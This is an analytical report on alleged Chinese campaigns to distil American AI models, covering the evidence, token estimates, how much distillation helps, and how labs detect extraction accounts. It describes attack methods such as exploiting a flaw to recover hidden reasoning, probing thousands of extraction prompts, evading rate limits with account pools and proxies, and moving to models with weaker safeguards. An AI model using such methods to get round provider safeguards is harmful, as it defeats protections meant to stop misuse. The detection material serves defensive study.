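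OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI first noticed the activity at the start of July and saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. The operators had exploited a flaw that let them recover the model's encrypted reasoning. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but said it didn't know whether all the activity was related.

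Those 16,000 prompts are far fewer than the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to the same company over three months. But OpenAI counted only prompts that matched one extraction pattern over two days, while Anthropic counted all the traffic it attributed to the lab.

### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange is one request and its answer, which together might contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A coding agent, for example, may resend a long conversation and several files with every step. None of the disclosures gives an average length, so converting exchanges to tokens requires assuming one.

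The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report come to 16 billion tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each, or 400 billion if they averaged 25,000. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. If those averaged 8,000 tokens, a reasonable length for a reasoning trace, the set contained 6.4 billion tokens, and the exchanges Anthropic reported would contain between 2.5 and 63 times as many.

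An average across the three labs would be misleading, because MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. On the same assumptions:

- **DeepSeek's** 150,000 exchanges contained between 0.15 and 3.75 billion tokens, less than its own 6.4 billion-token set even at the top of the range.
- **Moonshot's** 3.4 million contained between 3.4 and 85 billion, or 0.5 to 13 times that set.
- **MiniMax's** 13 million contained between 13 and 325 billion, or 2 to 51 times.

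So the February figures suggest a potentially major source of training data for MiniMax, but not for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July could be a major source, since they would contain between 12 and 303 billion tokens. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 151 billion and 3.8 trillion.

These totals overstate how much text a student model could learn from. They include the requests, which can be much longer than the answers in coding work, and exchanges used to clean data or run a product. Even so, a lab could collect a very large training set fairly cheaply. If each Alibaba exchange produced 1,000 tokens of answer, all 151 billion tokens would cost about $1.1 million at the reputable stations' price for Opus 4.8, plus the charge for the requests.

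### How far the evidence supports the accusations

Anthropic describes its evidence in more detail than the other accusers do. In February it said it had compared IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that MiniMax's activity fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

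If these details are accurate, they point to particular labs rather than unknown users in China, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic published web domains, an internet address and app names for the dating-app studio, and no comparable list for the distillation campaigns. A company has good reason not to reveal how it catches people, but Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it supports chip export controls and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

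OpenAI published no technical evidence linking Moonshot to the July campaign and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". But like Anthropic, it describes Moonshot copying protected reasoning from one conversation and getting the model to reveal it in another. The similarity makes each account somewhat more credible, though less than two independent investigations would, because American labs share information about these campaigns. The method also isn't unique to Moonshot, since outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August.

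The government advisory may not be independent confirmation. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation behind it, and some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the public record.

Most of the 12 models DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3 are newer than R1, which is the clearest problem with the list. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly an ambiguous entry called "GPT-4 Mini" existed when R1 came out. The list also leaves out OpenAI's o1, the most obvious source for R1's reasoning.

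DeepSeek released updated versions of both R1 and V3 during 2025. The agencies may have meant those versions, which would explain most of the list. The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. But that figure comes from the original V3 report of December 2024, and nearly every model on the list is too recent to have supplied data for that model. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models later, or used GPT-4o earlier, but the advisory adds little to the case that the original R1 was a product of distillation.

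The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but this also doesn't match Anthropic's report from the same month. The report says that only one of Anthropic's distillation cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. The only such case it describes is that of Zhipu, which it says gave up on Fable. The government may have information from elsewhere, but Anthropic has published nothing that supports the advisory's claim about Fable.

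The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Distilling it would not have required any fraudulent accounts.

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese researchers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice exists, including at one of the accused companies, but they don't establish its scale, since 5,000 answers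 is far fewer than 151 million exchanges.

Evidence from the student models is weaker. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) cites a test in which a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got around several models' instructions about their identity. Qwen-Max's output then named Anthropic as its developer, and DeepSeek-V3's named OpenAI. A model could learn such statements from AI-written text on the web without anyone deliberately distilling Claude or GPT. Cheung also cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, so a well-documented finding of one would be much stronger evidence.

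No court has considered these allegations in a case between the companies. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

Chinese labs have very likely used American models on a large scale, but the specific figures come almost entirely from Anthropic's own account. Traffic counts can't establish the further claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development, because they don't show how much the labs' own engineering contributed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with advances in algorithms, data and model design.

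### The Chinese replies

Beijing has mostly attacked the accusations' framing and motives. The Chinese embassy called the April White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In July the commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. That is easy to believe because Chinese labs publish many open-weight models, but using a model whose licence allows distillation is different from getting around a ban with false accounts.

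The foreign ministry rejected the September advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that the advisory provided no evidence. This criticism is fair, since the published document lists models and capabilities but not the records behind them. None of these replies addresses the specific allegations about fraudulent accounts or forwarded requests.

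Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, their counterparts defended distillation but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, an American official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

The companies have made less information public. DeepSeek's statement to *Nature*'s referees was about how it trained R1, so it doesn't cover the accusations about its conduct in 2026. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about the research papers.

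### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies say the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns, but they don't explain why they think so in the passages that make this claim. It is also a fairly weak claim. By July 2026 American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in person, and the accusations had been public for over a year, so the government almost certainly knew of the allegations by then, whatever it knew about the campaigns themselves.

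There is better evidence that the Chinese government encourages distillation in general. The official documents in the Reuters review promote it as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models. Government support for the technique doesn't show that the government organised fraudulent accounts for the people who use it.

The forwarded requests suggest that Chinese security agencies were not supervising the campaigns closely. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent Claude surveillance data from a user who was probably affiliated with China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities. DeepSeek forwarded work on a police case-management system and requests that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. A security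 service directing these operations would have had an obvious reason to keep such material away from an American company. Some other part of the government could still have known about the campaigns or approved them, but the pattern looks more like companies pursuing their own commercial interests.

### Research with military ties

Some of the people distilling American models do work for the Chinese military. Cheung, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. In one, members of a PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code, and reported that the smaller models' summaries were almost as good as GPT-3.5's. In another, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They had an early OpenAI model answer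 each question eight times, then corrected the weaker answers by hand before using them for training.

Reuters later reported on more than 80 such papers and patents, in an article carried by MyJoyOnline. Its review overlaps with Jamestown's. According to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, Reuters started from Jamestown's research, checked it and found about two dozen more cases.

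Some of Cheung's evidence is weaker than his summary of it. He cites one paper as showing how researchers hide distillation from the teacher's defences. Judging by its title, the paper is about a backdoor attack in federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model and one of them secretly tampers with it. That is a different problem from copying a model through its API. Three other references, including one to a paper on removing watermarks, also appear to be attached to the wrong claims. Those claims may still be true, but they are harder to check.

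The models in these papers are also old. Cheung notes that Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, so the experiments mostly used models from 2023 and 2024. He therefore regards the results as the minimum of what Chinese researchers can now do. That is reasonable, but the papers document small models for narrow jobs such as summarising code and classifying text. They show that military-linked researchers find American outputs useful, but they don't connect the PLA to the much larger campaigns attributed to Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Cheung also says that distillation's role in Chinese AI is "not decisive".

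## How much distillation delivers and where it stops

How much a student model gains from its teacher's answers depends on what the answers contain, how capable the student already is, and what training follows. Researchers have measured the gain for open models, where they can see most of these factors. They don't have this information for the Chinese models at the centre of the dispute, so opinions on distillation's role in those models range from a handy shortcut to the foundation of Chinese AI.

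### From copied style to copied skill

In an early test, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. Crowd workers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on standard benchmarks the models closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

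Reasoning traces changed this, at least for problems with checkable answers, because they also include the working. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis from a research group that tracks AI progress, collects the scores of four Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. MATH, like AIME, is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Each size is the number of weights the model uses for each token.

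| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter student reaches 87% of R1's AIME score, but the smallest reaches only 36%. The smallest student's GPQA score overstates its ability, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%.

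*DeepSeek-R1* also compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model scored 47% on AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after training on R1's answers. Reinforcement learning alone brought DeepSeek's own, much larger base model within two points of the finished R1, so that model hardly needed examples. Imitation seems to help most when a student is too weak to find many good solutions by itself. A Chinese lab with a strong base model therefore has less to gain from distillation than the small students' results suggest, though this comparison covers only mathematics.

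### What the gain is worth in computing power

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch tried to estimate how much of such a gap distillation could close. Judging by the models distilled from R1, distillation let a model reach a given GPQA score with several times less pre-training compute, and a given MATH score with at least a hundred times less.

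Such a large difference between two tests suggests that distillation raises some scores much more than general ability. Epoch AI therefore looked at broader cases. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they came from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

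These cases aren't quite comparable, since one shows a model needing less training data and the other shows a model needing fewer weights. OpenAI also had full access to its own teacher models, which a Chinese lab would not have. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If the gain were fourfold, for example, a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power could perform as if it had two-fifths.

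Using the data well is probably harder than collecting enough of it. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes only around 4 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in the Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that researchers have seen many cases where a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. He adds in *How distillation is used today* that groups building open reasoning datasets have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better.

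### How far behind Chinese models are

The lag between Chinese and American models reflects everything Chinese labs do, including distillation. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

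Comparisons between open-weight and closed models give somewhat shorter lags. They are a rough substitute for comparing Chinese and American models, since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 70 narrow tests of cyber skills, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

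| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, general ability | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber skills | Published July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

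A reasonable figure for 2026 is therefore four to eight months. The latest of these measurements is from July, and American labs have released stronger models since.

A single score also doesn't show large differences between skills. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 on Epoch AI's index and Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 158. That five-point gap is smaller than this year's average of eight points between closed and open-weight models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, which is also the percentage difference between those two scores.

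In tests of hacking ability, however, Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

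The White House said in its April memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. Both claims can be true. AISI found that the next version, GLM-5.2, came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, but in the joint tests it was even further behind the newest American models than Kimi K3 was.

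### Core or supplement

CyberScoop quotes the NSA, CISA and FBI as claiming that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI development. The agencies based this claim largely on the scale of the campaigns.

Sokhansanj draws the opposite conclusion from the number of exchanges, pointing out that DeepSeek made only 150,000 of the 16 million that Anthropic disclosed in February, yet its models are among China's most powerful. Lambert likewise expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on its V4 model, and thought a small team had probably made them without much of the company knowing.

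Anthropic's September figures weaken this argument more for DeepSeek's future models than for its past ones. At the rate Anthropic reported for July, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in just over four hours, which is too much for a small experiment. But V4 Pro was already available in April, so the July exchanges can't explain how good it was. DeepSeek may still have distilled more for its earlier models than the February figure suggests, since Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service.

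*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distilled data gives a model a good start, but that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Beren, whose company Zyphra also distils other models, says distillation is vastly cheaper than paying experts to write out their reasoning, as American labs do through companies such as Scale and Surge. If Chinese labs lost access to American models, they could hire Chinese experts instead. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies.

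Beren is probably right about imitation, but separates it too sharply from reinforcement learning. The post lists diverse, cheat-resistant training environments as one of the bottlenecks. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop such environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. So an American model can help with reinforcement learning even though the student model has to make its own attempts. Some of this is closer to using Claude as an engineer than to distillation in the usual sense, but a lab that lost access to Claude would lose both kinds of help.

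Lambert is more sceptical about using American models as judges. He says Anthropic's evidence of this involved very few samples, model graders are messy, and labs couldn't afford to use a model like Fable throughout reinforcement learning.

The evidence that distillation matters is mostly indirect. CNAS argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping these companies. But a modest improvement would justify the expense, since even the answers from Alibaba's alleged campaign would have cost only about a million dollars at grey-market prices. The labs' persistence is better evidence, since they kept replacing banned accounts and risked American sanctions.

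CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It adds that China has a relatively small industry for expert-written data, so labs may depend on distillation instead. Beren would say that the labs haven't built the industry because they haven't needed it. These explanations differ mainly in how long a lab would take to recover from losing access to its teacher model. With a lag of four to eight months, even a temporary setback could matter.

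Anthropic is in a better position to measure how much distillation delivers, because it can distil its own models under controlled conditions. It says its research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. But it doesn't give scores, describe the student models or say how many exchanges it used. Wildeford and Bearman want a crackdown, but even they call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

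On the public evidence, distillation is better described as a "supplement" than as "core", though it may be a valuable one. Lambert thinks it helps most when a lab moves into a field where American models are far ahead, such as the physics problems in the CritPt benchmark. The teacher model supplies a first set of worked examples. The lab must then do a great deal of filtering and reinforcement learning itself, and Lambert expects this part to keep growing.

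### Why outsiders cannot isolate the effect

A direct test of how much distillation helps would mean training the same Chinese model with and without distilled data, keeping everything else the same. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this because they don't have the developer's base model or its own training data, and the distilled answers are scattered among several American providers. Even if they had everything, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result could also go out of date quickly, because labs keep changing how they use their teacher models.

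Benchmark scores don't show how much distillation contributes. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI. That could be because science and coding are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies concentrated on those fields because they make money.

SCSP's approximate figures put the American lead on Epoch AI's index at 26 points in September 2023, three points in January 2025, when R1 came out, and nine points in November 2025. The lead therefore grew in 2025, when, according to the American agencies, Chinese labs were distilling on an industrial scale. Distillation might still have kept it from growing further.

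It is hard to tell from the recent crackdown on distillation how much distillation helps, because too much else is changing at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and points to chip export controls as well as the crackdown. Labs can also switch to a different teacher model. According to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, many Chinese developers have turned to Google's models since Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences.

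Distillation is one of several ways American influence reaches Chinese models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also lists smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff. It calls distillation's influence "plausibly significant", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Smaller experiments could still rule out the more extreme claims, though they wouldn't produce an exact figure for Kimi or Qwen. CNAS suggests measuring the gain from each method with student models of different sizes, and Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether distillation improves dangerous skills in particular.

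### Models that outsiders cannot query

The release gap is distillation's firmest limit. Anthropic says all the campaigns it detected targeted generally available models, and that it has seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. This doesn't show that Chinese labs weren't interested, because a lab without an account that can reach Mythos can't make an attempt that Anthropic would notice.

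Outsiders can still gain some of an unreleased model's ability indirectly. Lambert says frontier labs use internal models to generate training data for the models they sell, and that this helped a version of Claude Sonnet overtake the larger Opus available at the time. A Chinese lab that distils the public model may therefore gain some of the internal model's ability. But it has to wait for the release, and it gets only what the first round of distillation passed on to the public model.

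CAISI measured the eight-month lag by comparing publicly released models. This leaves out any models that American or Chinese labs have kept to themselves, so the true gap between the two countries' best models could be larger or smaller.

### Hidden reasoning

Lambert says that without the teacher's reasoning tokens, distilled data would be "very hard to train on". If American labs could keep the reasoning secret, distillers would get only answers and summaries.

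So far distillers have only partly succeeded in extracting private reasoning. Anthropic describes a lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full private reasoning, but reports from Anthropic and OpenAI in September now provide some.

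Chinese labs also need American reasoning traces less than they did in 2024. Anyone can read the reasoning of R1 and other open-weight models, so a lab can learn the basic technique from them. Hiding the reasoning of a new American model protects only what that model does better than the open ones.

### Skills behind safeguards

Safeguards can prevent a distiller from copying a skill even when the model is sold publicly. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, but the model's safeguards made the results worse and Zhipu gave up. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Strong safeguards on one model therefore help less when distillers can use another capable model with weaker ones.

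The joint British and American tests ran the American models with these safeguards turned off. Part of Kimi K3's disadvantage may therefore come from skills that the public versions of its rivals refuse to demonstrate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that the results support the allegations of distillation against Chinese developers. The results are weak evidence for this, because a lab that had never distilled anything could get the same results if it had spent less on training for cyber attacks.

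Anthropic warns that withholding a subject may not be enough. It says its experiments show that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about biology or cybersecurity, because general reasoning carries over. Kimi K3's results suggest that this carryover has limits, at least for the most difficult attacks. But Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for Kimi K3 to have been trained on its outputs, so the tests don't show what a model distilled from the newest public models could do.

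The teacher's refusals don't carry over to the student. Kimi K3 tried to develop attacks when asked, and completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A distilled model that is worse at hacking than its teacher can still be more useful to a criminal if the teacher refuses to help.

### Computing power and a strong base

A student model still needs its own reinforcement learning, even with distillation. Lambert says that generating answers uses most of the compute in this stage, and that the student must generate those answers itself. The lab also needs training environments, reliable ways to check the results and engineers who can keep the system running.

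Distillation saves a lab much of the computing power needed to make training data, which is why Lambert calls it "a shortcut to more compute". His team used millions of hours of chip time on a government supercomputer and a commercial cloud to make the data for Olmo 3. A Chinese lab that gets such data from Claude is in effect using Anthropic's chips for this work, which leaves more of the lab's own chips for reinforcement learning.

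Distillation still requires chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Making the student smaller saves chips but sacrifices some ability, as R1's students showed. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

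### The time it takes to copy

A lab can start collecting answers within a day of a model's release, as MiniMax allegedly did. It then has to filter the answers, fine-tune the student, run reinforcement learning and test the result, which takes longer. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take, and the leading labs keep improving during that time.

The delay adds to the release gap. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January, spends three months testing it and releases it in April. A Chinese lab starts distilling it at once and needs four months, so its student is ready in August. Even if the copy is perfect, the student is then four months behind the public model and seven months behind the internal one. With other invented numbers, the delay changes as follows:

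| Time before release | Time to copy | Behind the public model | Behind the internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | 10 months |

Faster copying reduces the lag, but never below the time the American lab waited before releasing its model. If the lab had finished a stronger model in July, the student model released in August would be a full generation behind.

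The actual lag can differ from this calculation. Copies are rarely perfect, which makes the lag longer, but a lab's own research can shorten it or even take the student past its teacher. The balance between copying and research would matter most if American labs slowed down, the case that concerns tilmanr and Schaeffer. A lab that relied entirely on copying would catch up with the last model it could query and stop there, while a lab with good research and enough chips of its own could keep improving.

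## How labs find and shut out accounts used for extraction

A distiller has to keep getting answers from the teacher model, usually through hundreds or thousands of accounts. American labs try to stop this by refusing some customers at sign-up, watching how the rest behave, and banning accounts that seem to be collecting training data. These accounts are hard to identify because they are rare and many honest customers also send large volumes of repetitive requests.

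### What a lab can look at

CNAS sorts the available evidence into four kinds of signal, each of which a distiller can try to disguise.

| Signal | What it covers | How a distiller can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the requests ask for and what the model answers | Wording requests so that automatic filters miss them |
| Identity | Email address, payment details, API key, age of the account | Using bought or stolen credentials |
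| Network | IP address, home or company connection, match with the registered country | Sending requests through proxies |
| Behaviour | Volume over time, templates repeated across accounts, sudden moves to a new model | Mixing the requests with ordinary traffic |

A lab that serves a model through its own API sees nearly all of these signals. Prompts are the hardest to hide, because the model has to receive a request to answer it.

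### Checks at sign-up

Anthropic and OpenAI try to stop suspicious accounts at the start. A regional block rejects customers whose IP address or billing details point to a country the lab doesn't serve. Customers can get around the IP check by using a proxy in a permitted country, so labs also look for mismatches, such as an account registered in one country that always connects from another.

In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. By September, Anthropic could also require existing customers to prove their identity if it saw signs that they were reselling Claude or connecting from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail this check.

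Checking identity only on suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but it misses accounts the lab doesn't yet suspect. Passing the check also doesn't show who will use the account later, because a stranger can be recruited to pass it with a genuine passport.

### Scoring requests

Once an account is open, the lab can pass its requests through a classifier, a model trained to recognise a particular kind of content. The classifier gives each request a score, and the lab sets the score at which it will act. A lower threshold catches more distillers but also flags more honest customers.

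Anthropic has built several classifiers to detect distillation. They look for prompts meant to draw out Claude's reasoning, among other things. When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. It strengthened these classifiers when it launched Fable 5. Neither of its two reports on distillation gives the classifiers' error rates.

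A single prompt is often weak evidence of extraction. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete, transparent reasoning, which any business customer might request. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic therefore also looks for patterns across many requests, which it calls behavioral fingerprinting.

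Some prompts used for extraction are genuine questions from ordinary users. Moonshot, for example, allegedly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude. A classifier might detect a later attempt to extract the reasoning, but it would have little basis for flagging the original question.

### Usage patterns and rate limits

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to watch for traffic on the scale of a large business, usage out of proportion to the customer's subscriptions, and new accounts that start at maximum usage instead of building up slowly, as honest customers usually do. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, lists two more of the advisory's warning signs: several IP addresses sharing one account, and use around the clock without the idle periods a person would have. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies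 Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies also describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands or even millions of queries on one topic.

The agencies also recommend rate limits, which cap how much an account can use in a given period. A limit works best when each account carries a lot of traffic, and the campaigns described so far differ enormously in this respect. Dividing the published requests by the published accounts gives these averages:

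| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, two days in July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 |

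These figures are rough. Some accounts surely did much more than the average, and the same accounts may have carried other traffic. The Zhipu figure assumes all requests Anthropic counted in its reasoning-extraction pipeline came through those 273 accounts. OpenAI counted only prompts that matched one extraction pattern.

A cap of 500 requests a day would, on average, have affected only the Alibaba accounts. It would also have stopped an honest programmer whose coding agent sends a new request at every step. A cap of 50 would have caught Zhipu as well, but Alibaba could have sent its 3 million requests under that cap with 60,000 accounts. The cap would still have helped, because Alibaba would have had to pay for the extra accounts. According to Paganini's summary of the advisory, StepFun already used software to spread requests across pools of accounts and get around rate limits.

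### Why labs combine signals

Suppose a lab has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its detector flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 1% of the others. It would flag 900 accounts correctly and 9,990 wrongly. If the lab banned them all, about 11 out of 12 banned accounts would belong to honest customers.

The detector isn't bad. Honest accounts outnumber the distillers' by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the distillers do. A flag is 90 times as likely for a distiller's account as for an honest one, so it raises the odds that an account belongs to a distiller from 1 in 999 to 90 in 999:

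(1 / 999) × (0.90 / 0.01) = 90 / 999, or about 1 to 11.

If the lab adds a second detector that is just as good and makes its mistakes independently, 810 distillers and about 100 honest customers are flagged by both. The odds are then about 8 to 1 that such an account is a distiller's. Adding a third such detector leaves 729 distillers and one honest customer. But because the lab acts only when every detector agrees, 271 distillers now escape.

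This calculation assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. A company that runs automated software tests every night may send thousands of similar requests and never go idle, so it would set off several behavioural alarms at once. If the second detector flagged 20% of the honest accounts that the first had flagged, about 2,000 of them would remain alongside the 810 distillers, and most bans would still be mistakes.

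A lab learns more by combining signals that fail for different reasons. A repeated prompt template and a payment card that appears on dozens of accounts together are stronger evidence than two measures of heavy use. The lab can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. It might respond to a single signal with an identity check, which an honest customer can pass, and ban only accounts that show several unrelated signals.

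### From suspicious accounts to an organisation

Anthropic says it tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. In DeepSeek's earlier campaign, the accounts used the same payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times.

Grouping accounts makes even an ordinary detector much more useful. Among 50 accounts that share a payment card, the first detector from the example above should flag an average of 0.5 if the accounts are honest and 45 if they belong to a distiller. A lab that investigates any group with at least ten flags would catch practically every distiller's group of this size, while chance alone would produce that many flags in an honest group less than once in ten billion times.

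In practice, the detector's mistakes are less random than that. Fifty employees of one company may share a payment card and do the same unusual work, so the detector could wrongly flag all of them. The lab still has to find out who they are, but it can investigate one organisation instead of fifty separate accounts.

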